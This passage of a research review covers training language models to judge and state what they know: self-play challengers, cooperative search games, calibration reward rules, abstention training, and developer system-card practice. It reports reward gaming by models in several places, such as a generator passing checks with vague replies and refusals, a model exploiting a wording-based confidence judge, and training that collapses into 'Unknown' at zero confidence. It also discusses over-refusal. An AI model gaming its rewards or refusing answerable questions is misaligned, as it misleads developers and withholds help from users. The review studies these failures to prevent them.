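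Human labels help somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that the average score across the seven mathematics tests was 50.6 after training on problems with known answers, 49.9 after training on R-Zero's own problems, and 51.0 after training on both together. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems worked better still, beating the labelled problems alone by 2.35 points. The researchers suggest that the model gains reasoning ability from its own problems and then makes better use of the accurate labels. Ending on correct labels might also undo some of the confident errors from the earlier stage, but they didn't test for that.

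The more direct fix is to stop using the answerer's own replies to decide which answer is correct, for example by drawing the questions from documents that only the challenger sees. A false date is then no longer marked correct just because ten replies agree on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without an outside reference, a model that settles on a consistent error has no way to correct it.

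### Miscalibration without an answer key

These experiments leave the effect on self-knowledge mostly unmeasured. Huang and colleagues evaluated R-Zero by accuracy on ten benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used accuracy on three, and the Meta team used win rates. These scores don't measure whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy better or worse after training, or whether it declined the right questions. KnowRL comes nearest with its SelfAware scores, but it doesn't compare the models' judgments with their success on questions that have answers. That comparison would be easy to make for R-Zero, since its benchmarks already have answer keys. A researcher could ask the model for its confidence on the same problems before and after training and compare the Brier scores.

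KnowRL rewards agreement, R-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models* reward partial disagreement, and *Language Self-Play* rewards low scores from a reward model. None of them rewards the challenger when the answerer is miscalibrated. It would be easy to have the answerer state its confidence, but with a majority vote as the answer key, the challenger's reward would depend on how well that confidence matched agreement with the majority rather than correctness.

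Suppose the answerer is asked for the year of a treaty ten times. It gives the same wrong year nine times and a different wrong year once, stating 90 percent confidence each time. If the majority vote sets the label, nine answers count as correct and the mean Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.09. The stated confidence matches the rate of agreement, so the excess error is zero and the challenger gets no reward. If the label instead comes from a document that gives the right year, all ten answers are wrong and the mean Brier score is 0.81, all of it excess error.

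## Training with answers checked from outside

With an outside answer key, a model no longer gets credit for repeating its own mistakes. The key also lets a developer train the model more simply, without a second player, by rewarding it directly for answering correctly and stating its confidence honestly. Self-play is worth the extra effort only if it teaches the model more than this direct reward does.

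### An opponent that writes false answers

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained two copies of a small model against each other. One copy, the generator, reads a question with some passages and writes a false answer. The other, the detector, reads the same passages and decides whether they support the answer. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the passages or adds something they don't contain.

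The detector first learns from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported parts. The generator starts with only an instruction to write something plausible and wrong. A round of self-play then goes as follows:

1. The generator writes false answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question set that supplies passages and a correct answer for each question.
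2. The detector judges each false answer ten times.
3. The generator earns a reward for false answers that the detector often misses, and learns from it while the detector stays fixed.
4. The updated generator writes new false answers, and the original model writes faithful ones to balance them.
5. The detector trains on the mixture, earning 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

If the detector catches a false answer in a fraction r of its attempts, the generator receives a reward of 1 − r, so an answer caught once in ten attempts receives 0.9. An answer that the detector never catches receives no reward, because Yang and colleagues want errors that are hard but still possible to learn from. As with R-Zero, the generator therefore has no incentive to look for the most consistent errors, which here are the ones the detector misses every time.

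The answer key mainly keeps the generator from being rewarded for true answers, which are the easiest "errors" to get past the detector. The generator earns a reward only if its answer omits HotpotQA's correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the passages. During training, it began to pass the first check with vague replies and refusals. For example, one question asks when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. A reply that William Crookes was active in the mid-19th century omits the year without saying anything false. The generator now loses a point for such replies.

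These checks were essential. Without the checks for false content, all 500 of the generator's test answers earned a reward, but none of the ten that the researchers read was false. With every safeguard in place, 91 of the 500 earned a reward, and nine of the ten they read were false. Ten is a small sample, but it suggests that a noticeable share of the detector's training labels may still be wrong.

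### How much the opponent helped

The table gives average F1 scores on RAGTruth for detectors built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o for comparison. Some of the detectors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Detector | Reasons first? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own filtered explanations | yes | 67.4 |
| Then rewarded for matching human labels | yes | 70.1 |
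| Self-play, one round | yes | 72.9 |
| Self-play, three rounds | yes | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 74.5 |
| Trained on human labels | no | 78.9 |
| Then one round of self-play | no | 80.5 |

Self-play did better than a plain reward for matching the human labels, although it also used a different set of questions. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter detector nearly matched GPT-4o, which is the result Yang and colleagues emphasise. Supervised training on the human labels, without reasoning, had already produced a better detector than both, and adding self-play improved that detector by only 1.6 points.

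Another experiment comes closer to measuring what the opponent contributes. Yang and colleagues replaced the trained generator with the original model, which never adapted to the detector, and kept the total amount of reinforcement learning the same. They used Qwen3-4B and tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 11 tests of how well a model judges whether documents support claims.

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
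|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the detector | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the evolving generator. The 10.8-point gap after the second round supports this less than its size suggests, because nearly all of it comes from the decline of the detector trained against the fixed generator. The detector trained against the adapting generator improved by only 0.6 points in that round. Stopping after one round with the fixed generator would have produced a detector 1.1 points worse than the one from the full game. In this experiment, the adapting generator's main benefit was to provide examples that the detector could keep training on without getting worse.

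None of this measures self-knowledge, because the detector only has to compare a claim with the passages it is given. It could do this perfectly while being unable to predict whether it could give the year of Crookes's death from memory. A good detector could still be useful in a game that tests self-knowledge, by checking closed-book answers against documents the answerer hasn't seen.

### A game with a shared reward

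Players can also learn to signal what they know by working together. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t lie to your friends*, trained a model in groups of three. One player, the asker, receives a question but can't look anything up. One helper can search Wikipedia, and the other can search PubMed, a database of biomedical research. All three are the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and differ only in their instructions and the tools they can use. The game has four moves:

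- **Ask** passes the question to the helpers.
- **Search** looks the question up in the player's own library and shows the player the passages found.
- **Answer** gives a reply and marks it as confident.
- **Hedge** gives a reply and marks it as a guess.

In one game, the asker asks two helpers where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches, finds a passage about the Forges de Pompey near Nancy, and answers. The other doesn't search and offers a hedged guess that the iron came from Australia. The asker sees both replies with their labels and chooses the confident one, which is correct.

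Every player receives the same reward: the final answer's score minus a small penalty for each search. The score measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference answer. If a helper presents a guess as a confident answer, the asker may choose it over a correct reply, which lowers the reward for every player, including that helper. The labels had some effect even before training. When one helper answered and the other hedged, the asker passed on the confident reply 80 percent of the time.

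### Why lucky guesses need filtering

Eisenstein and colleagues play each question 32 times and train the model on a successful game. Choosing the game with the highest reward would often teach the model to guess when it doesn't know. Suppose a search lowers the reward by 0.05. In 20 of the 32 games, the helpers guess, and two of the guesses are right. In the other 12, the Wikipedia helper searches, and nine of the answers are right. The two lucky guesses earn 1, while a successful search earns only 0.95, so choosing by reward would train the model on a lucky guess.

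The method therefore groups the games by their sequence of moves and compares the averages. Guessing earns 0.10 on average and searching earns 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, so the method picks searching and trains on the best game in which the players searched. It leaves out of the training set any question on which no sequence averages more than 0.1. The principle is the same as asking a model a question many times before labelling it "known", but applied to the players' moves.

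### When honesty pays

Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two helpers. Each can search and then answer confidently, or guess and hedge. If only one helper searches, the asker takes that helper's reply. Otherwise it picks a reply at random. Let α₁ and α₂ be the helpers' chances of being right after searching, β their chance of being right by guessing, and δ the penalty for searching.

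In this example, α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = 0.3, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. The first helper's library is useful for this question, while the second's is worse than guessing. Each cell gives the first helper's expected reward and then the second's.

| | Second helper searches | Second helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First helper searches** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| **First helper guesses** | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40 |

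The only equilibrium is for the first helper to search and the second to guess. If the first stopped searching, its reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.40. If the second started searching, its reward would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, because the asker would then choose its poor answer half the time. In every other combination of choices, at least one helper gains by switching.

Theorem 4.1 gives the general conditions. With α₁ greater than α₂, and leaving aside exact ties, the game has a single equilibrium in which neither helper randomises if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

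α₁ > α₂ + 2δ  or  α₂ < β + δ

In that equilibrium, if α₁ > β + δ, only the first helper searches; otherwise, both guess. Both conditions hold in the example, since 0.8 > 0.4 and 0.3 < 0.45.

The first condition comes from the case where both helpers search. The first helper then earns (α₁ + α₂)/2 − δ, and would earn α₂ if it stopped, so searching is better if α₁ > α₂ + 2δ. If the second library were nearly as good as the first, with α₂ = 0.75, neither condition would hold. There would then be two equilibria, each with only one helper searching, and the group could settle on the worse library. The helpers therefore learn most from the game when their resources clearly differ.

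The penalty for searching also rewards helpers for recognising when they know enough to answer without it. If they could answer a question correctly from memory 90 percent of the time and searching would raise that only to 92 percent, the best outcome would be for neither to search. But the theorem assumes that both helpers are equally likely to guess correctly, because they are copies of one model. When neither has a useful library, it therefore hardly matters which reply the asker chooses. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the game might not teach a model to judge its closed-book answers.

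### Results on four question sets

The model trained on questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. The tests included two sets it had not trained on, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions. During testing, one copy of the model worked alone with one library and could answer, hedge or search. The table gives word-match scores, where 1 is a perfect match, and the share of questions on which the model searched. "Direct labels" is a control that uses no game and trains the model to answer when a sampled reply is mostly right and to hedge otherwise.

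| Question set and library | Untrained: score | Untrained: searches | Game: score | Game: searches | Direct labels: score | Direct labels: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, PubMed | 0.577 | 98.4% | 0.568 | 22.8% | 0.568 | 18.0% |
| PopQA, Wikipedia | 0.338 | 99.5% | 0.321 | 48.0% | 0.293 | 18.8% |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 0.407 | 97.8% | 0.404 | 20.5% | 0.395 | 9.2% |
| EntityQuestions, Wikipedia | 0.521 | 99.4% | 0.434 | 36.2% | 0.373 | 13.1% |

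The untrained model searched for almost everything. After the game, it searched half as often or less and lost little accuracy on three of the four question sets. On EntityQuestions, which asks about obscure subjects, it searched too little and its score fell by 0.087. The benefit was clearest on BioASQ questions when the model could search only Wikipedia, the wrong source for them. The untrained model scored 0.423 and the trained one 0.538, because irrelevant passages often misled the untrained model.

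Direct labels led to even fewer searches, which hurt performance on PopQA and EntityQuestions. This may be because the control takes the best of several sampled replies, so a lucky guess can count as knowledge. The game filters out such guesses, so its advantage here may come partly from the filter rather than from cooperation.

For closed-book questions, the researchers ranked each question by how strongly the model preferred answering to hedging, then checked whether it answered the top-ranked questions better. On BioASQ and PopQA, direct labels gave the best ranking, the game was slightly worse, and both did much better than the untrained model. On the two new question sets, all three performed similarly. When an answer key was available, the game was no better than direct labels at teaching the model which facts it had stored.

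Another control shows that the incentives still mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues let the asker see which library each helper had. The asker could learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions whether it answered or hedged, so the helpers had less reason to hedge honestly. The model, questions and answer key stayed the same, but the closed-book ranking became much worse. Task scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

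In the earlier *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained a speaker model with a simulated listener that decides whether to accept each answer. The speaker does best when the listener accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so it has to sound sure only when it is likely to be right. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers from the trained models and about as many correct ones. This is good evidence that confidence learned in a game can help users, although the listener is more like a user than an opponent.

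### One player and a scoring rule

The simplest way to train with an answer key doesn't require a self-play partner. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward depends on that confidence and whether the answer is correct. The obvious choice of reward is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or log loss. With log loss, the reward is ln(c) for a correct answer stated at confidence c and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

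Log loss has the same weakness as the Brier score, in that a model can score almost perfectly by giving useless answers with zero confidence. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If it states 80 percent confidence, it earns about −0.50 on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

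*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that this happens in practice. The paper reports experiments with Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on four question sets, two in mathematics and two in reading. With log loss alone, accuracy was between 0 and 0.03 percent in every set and at every level of difficulty, and the Brier score alone did no better. The model was plainly able to answer some of these questions, since it got 95.4 percent of the easy ones in BigMath, one of the mathematics sets, right when training rewarded only correct answers. In some of the cases with near-zero accuracy, the trained model replies "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

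Adding a point for correctness can prevent the collapse, but only if the point is large enough compared with the penalty. This is the approach of RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). It gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

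If the model's chance of being right is p and it reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never below zero and rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right and stating its honest confidence. Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under five rules. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under all of them.

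| Chance of being right | Log loss alone | Brier score alone | One point plus log loss | One point, double squared error | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.61 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

A proper scoring rule avoids this weakness if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0 at zero confidence. With the double penalty, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model can gain by answering wrong on purpose.

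### Partial and total collapse

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. The researchers modified HotpotQA by removing two passages from each question. Both removed passages were irrelevant for the easy questions, one was relevant for the medium questions, and both were relevant for the hard questions, so the model had to answer the hard ones from its stored knowledge. The last column gives results for the easy questions in DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. All figures are the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct.

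| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Log loss alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One point plus log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| One point, double squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |

With the double penalty, the model lost about 16 percent of its correct answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54 percent on the hard ones. This roughly matches the formula, under which giving up has a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below one half. The reward therefore acts as a rule for abstaining, which some developers might want. But on DeepMath, the model gave up on almost everything, even though it could answer more than half of the easy questions. Developers can't rely on such a reward to make the model give up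 only when it should.

The collapse also depended on the questions. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, the two faulty mixed rewards reduced accuracy only slightly or moderately, so a developer who tested one on those datasets could miss the problem. Giving log loss a smaller weight can make it safe. The researchers converted whole-number confidences from 0 to 100 into probabilities, the lowest of which was 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a correct answer at that confidence earns zero, and accuracy stayed close to its level when the reward was correctness alone.

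Passing the test for safety doesn't guarantee good results either. One reward that passed reached only 33.1 percent on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53.1 percent for correctness alone. Rewards also differ in the direction of their mistakes. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, while the RLCR reward produced a well-calibrated model on BigMath. The models were small, with reasoning modes switched off, and most of their questions came with passages or required calculation. Even so, the experiments show that a single player with a good scoring rule can learn both to answer and to state a reasonable confidence, and an adversarial game would have to improve on that.

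### Learning when to decline

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested plain training on closed-book questions. They used the scaled threshold rule described earlier, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK", and compared two ways of improving Qwen3-14B.

The first was reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, in four versions with three runs each. The second left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which answers to release. The selector was a copy of the same model with a small set of added weights. The researchers trained it on 8,000 of the original model's answers, which a program had marked right or wrong by matching them to reference answers. They then used another 500 questions to convert the selector's scores into probabilities. As a baseline that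 took little compute, they used the original model's P(True) rating of its own answer, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The model had not trained on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
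| Original model, told the threshold | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated P(True) | 0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always declining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

In all three runs on TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the calibrated ratings did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Using the same 8,000 labels to readjust the original ratings made no difference, so the gain didn't come from the extra labels alone. The selector had learned something new about which combinations of question and answer were reliable.

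On NQ-Open, it would have been better to decline every question. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for the original ratings. But at a threshold of 0.85, where at most 15 percent of the released answers should have been wrong, the program marked 33.8 percent of them wrong. As in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, the ranking carried over to new questions better than the decision about when to answer.

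### Why a reward may fail to teach abstention

The differences between the reinforcement-learning versions were too uncertain to show that any of the tested changes helped. For instance, making the penalty follow the stated threshold raised the score in two runs and lowered it in the third. Terven and colleagues point out one possible difficulty with their method, which samples eight replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If all eight replies are attempts and six are right, a correct reply earns 0.4 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.1 at a threshold of 0.9. The other rewards also fall by 0.3, so the correct reply is about 0.29 above the average of the other seven in both cases, and the higher penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

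The threshold matters only when at least one of the eight replies is "IDK". A model that always attempts an answer therefore gets no signal about when to decline, however large the penalty. An opponent that found the model's worst mistakes wouldn't solve this alone. The developer would also need to make the model decline sometimes, for example with a few supervised examples before reinforcement learning.

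The answer key also led the program to mark some correct answers wrong. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 such errors, usually in acceptable answers worded differently from the reference. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. Correcting the reviewed labels left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its score on NQ-Open to about −0.004, still no better than declining every question. But the selector had trained on labels of the same kind, and a challenger that searched for confident errors would find many correct answers that had been marked wrong.

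### Separating the opponent from the answer key

None of these studies measures how much an opponent adds to self-knowledge when the answer key stays the same. Yang and colleagues come closest with a fixed generator, which cannot adapt, and the same source of labels, but their detector learns to check text against passages rather than to judge its own knowledge. Eisenstein and colleagues measure whether a model knows when to answer, and they vary the incentives while keeping the key, but their players cooperate. The reward-function comparison and the abstention study use a single player or a separate selector, so their gains show how much training with an answer key can help without an opponent.

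A fairly simple experiment, still missing, would test whether the challenger needs to be trained. A developer could train three copies of one model with the RLCR reward, using questions and answers that a challenger draws from documents. The first copy would get randomly chosen questions from a fixed challenger. The second would get questions from the same challenger that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, mixed with enough ordinary questions to keep it from declining everything. The third would get the same mixture, but its difficult questions would come from a challenger trained to find confident mistakes. If the second copy did as well as the third, the benefit would come from choosing difficult questions, and training the challenger would be unnecessary.

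All three copies should train on the same number of marked answers, and the comparison should also count the work of finding the questions. A trained challenger might generate thousands of questions that never reach the answerer, and each would still need an answer from the key. The final test should use closed-book questions that no challenger has chosen, because the selection problem would otherwise distort the scores. It should report both the Brier score and accuracy, since the collapse under log loss shows that a model can be well calibrated even though it has stopped answering.

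## What developers do before release

Developers describe how they trained and tested a model in technical reports and in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. In November 2026, Reflection AI described in detail how it trained its model Beam to decline questions it can't answer. The method, which uses no opponent, draws questions from documents, takes labels from the model's own replies, and rewards "I don't know" when an answer would probably be wrong.

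### Questions from the pretraining text

Reflection AI generated closed-book questions with short answers from web documents in the pretraining corpus of its model, Beam. One question asks which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). Another asks what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his studio in Greenwich Village (1948). Reflection AI took the answers from the source documents and also verified them by search. It filtered out questions that had several valid answers, a false premise or an answer that changes over time, as well as questions that the source document couldn't answer.

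Beam's training data probably included the answers to these questions, but Beam won't have retained all of them, so the questions test its recall.

### Getting the model to decline at all

Before this training, Beam rarely declined anything, which would have left reinforcement learning with few refusals to reward, the difficulty that Terven and colleagues pointed out. Reflection AI gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads. Suppose it appears in a fraction π of the model's replies and earns rewards g standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Its log-odds L, which is ln(π ÷ (1 − π)), then changes at the rate

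dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. The term π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour found in half the replies and about 0.01 for one found in 1 percent of them. With the same advantage in reward, the log-odds of the rare behaviour grow about 25 times more slowly. Reflection AI used the formula to forecast unwanted habits such as needless formatting, but the same reasoning applies to "I don't know".

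Reflection AI began with supervised examples. It took an earlier checkpoint of Beam that had already had some supervised training and sampled it 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. If the replies to a question were all refusals or wrong answers, and most were refusals, one refusal could become a training example. If they were all right answers or refusals, and most were right, one right answer could become a training example. About two-thirds of the examples were refusals. The whole set made up less than 1 percent of the supervised examples at this stage.

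The labels come from an earlier checkpoint, so some may be out of date for the model that trains on them, the problem Zhu and colleagues described. The reinforcement learning that follows can correct for some of these outdated labels because it scores new replies.

### Which questions can teach abstention

In that second stage, a judge model compares each final answer with the key. A right answer scores 1, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of 0.5, with one added to each score and the result halved.

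Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for the same question, and less likely if its reward is below it. The table uses illustrative numbers to show four possible outcomes for a question sampled 16 times. The last three columns show the reward for each kind of reply minus the average.

| Replies | Average reward | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
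| 10 wrong, 6 "I don't know" | 0.19 | – | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 16 wrong | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 12 right, 4 "I don't know" | 0.88 | +0.13 | −0.38 | – |
| 4 right, 12 wrong | 0.25 | +0.75 | – | −0.25 |

On the question about Herman Leonard's studio, if ten of the 16 replies give a wrong year and six decline, training makes the model more likely to decline. If all 16 give the wrong year, they all earn zero, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. If four are right and 12 are wrong, training favours the right year, but the model gets no evidence that declining would have been better than guessing.

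Reflection AI scored 16 replies to each candidate question and discarded any question whose replies all earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low-reward bands, it required at least one refusal, which would exclude the last case in the table.

This selection uses computing time efficiently, but it removes the questions most useful for finding confident errors. If Beam gets a fact wrong in all 16 replies, that fact is excluded from the reinforcement learning and from the supervised examples, which require a majority of refusals or right answers. Training can reduce such errors only if the caution Beam learns on other questions carries over to them.

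### Llama 3's knowledge probing

Meta had used an earlier version of this loop for Llama 3, which it described in 2024. Its knowledge probing went as follows:

1. Meta took a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about the snippet.
3. Llama 3 answered the question several times.
4. Llama 3 judged whether each answer was correct, using the snippet as the reference, and whether it was informative.
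5. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which Meta used as a training example.

The last step picks out the consistent errors that Beam's selection discards. Meta could use them because a supervised example shows the model a refusal directly, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only after the model produces one. Llama 3 performs every step, but it marks answers against the snippet rather than purely by its own beliefs. Since pretraining text can itself be wrong, Meta added a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

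### Hedged answers

Reflection AI first tried a reward with five levels. A confident right answer ranked highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a refusal, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection AI then switched to the three-level reward and told the judge to penalise empty replies and replies that offer several answers.

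A hedged answer now counts as a refusal. "Probably 1948" earns 0.5 whether or not the year is right, so the model can still offer a guess without being penalised for it. Reflection AI hoped this would stop flat refusals from spreading to tasks where a tentative answer is useful. However, a good hunch now earns the same reward as a bad one, and the model never has to give a probability, unlike with the rewards for calibrated confidence in the previous section.

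### Accuracy against abstention

To measure the trade-off, Reflection AI took 117 questions it had kept out of training and grouped them by how often the model had answered them correctly in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model made fewer confident errors, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly the same. Reflection AI concludes that the training reduces wrong answers by changing when the model answers, without adding to its knowledge or increasing the number of right answers.

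It also tracked 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge, with a measure called the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that aren't correct, including refusals. It needs to be read together with accuracy, as an invented example of 100 questions shows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
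| Before training | 40 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| After training, with well-placed refusals | 40 | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| After training, with too many refusals | 30 | 15 | 55 | 21% |

The over-cautious model has the lowest hallucination rate, although it withholds ten correct answers and makes no fewer errors than the model above it. Reflection AI therefore reports accuracy, wrong answers and refusals separately. Reflection AI also penalised unwarranted refusals elsewhere in training.

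Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41 percent of the test questions it declined at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12 percent. More reasoning had been leading the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, and the training largely stopped this. The two percentages are not based on the same set of questions, because the model's low-effort refusals changed with training.

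All these results come from an intermediate model. Reflection AI trained one model for conversation and conduct, including self-knowledge, and another for reasoning and using software tools. It then trained the final Beam to imitate both. The released version may therefore differ in which questions it answers and which it declines.

### Factual errors in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often Astra's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason.

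Neither measure shows whether Astra can identify questions it would get wrong. A reply that declines to answer contains no factual error, so the improvement could come from more knowledge, more caution or both. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, but different ones. On a test made up of the first model's errors, the second would look far better. If the conversations include some that users flagged because of Sol's errors, the comparison would exaggerate Astra's lead. OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually prone to errors and that the rates don't represent ordinary use.

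Another test in the same document comes closer to measuring abstention. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. However, a broken tool is easier to notice than a missing fact because the failure is visible in the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes how much a model knows from how readily it declines to answer closed-book questions. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. It was higher than every other Claude model's.

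A net score of this kind can be the same for two models even when one is better for some users. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, a model with 40 right and 30 wrong out of 100 scores 10, and so does one with 30 right and 20 wrong. If a wrong answer does a user three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the scores for that user are −50 and −30, and the user should prefer the second, more cautious model.

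Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on fixed question sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card, lists three: 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Graders marked each reply as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Fixed sets make it easy to compare models, but unlike Reflection AI's selection, they don't adapt to a new model's gaps.

Developers also use "calibrated" more loosely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes their system card as calling Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The remark comes from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model on scientific problems, and the model overrated how new some minor variations on existing work were. It misjudged the value of its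 own ideas, but the exercise didn't compare its stated confidence with how often its answers were correct.

### Opponents that adapt

Developers train models against adaptive opponents for purposes other than testing knowledge. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train its models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or other text that the model reads. In OpenAI's tests of these indirect attacks, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23 percent for Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. Other attackers seek harmful help over several turns and change their approach after each reply. Simulated users also pressure the model in long conversations about mental health.

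None of the practices described here uses such an opponent to find closed-book questions that a model answers confidently but wrongly. Reflection AI's method comes closest because it selects questions based on how the model answered them. But it only filters a pool of questions, and whatever writes them isn't rewarded for exposing errors and doesn't learn from the model's answers. Developers don't publish everything they do, so some may use one privately.

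The difference may exist because a judge can often recognise a successful attack from the transcript, but can't tell a false date from a true one that way. An attacker searching for factual errors would need an answer key, which documents like Reflection AI's could supply.

In OpenAI's fixed tests of resistance to harmful requests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had generated none of the training data. A developer could do the same with factual questions by training the model against one challenger and testing it against another. This would show whether the model had become more cautious about gaps in its knowledge or had only learned patterns in the first challenger's questions.

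## Tests of whether a model's self-knowledge is reliable

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may only have learned what hard questions look like. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. That rule would work fairly well, because models know less about rare things, but it would work about as well for any other model of similar size. The model would wrongly hedge about an obscure treaty it remembers, and would answer without hedging about a famous one it has wrong.

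Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, and their results suggested that only a small part of a model's predictions is specific to that model. Researchers have tried to isolate this part in several later experiments.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared each model with an outside predictor, a second model that had learned the same facts about the first. The experiment went as follows:

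1. They recorded a model's replies to simple prompts, such as a request to continue a list of animals.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 30,000 questions about properties of its own replies, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number was even.
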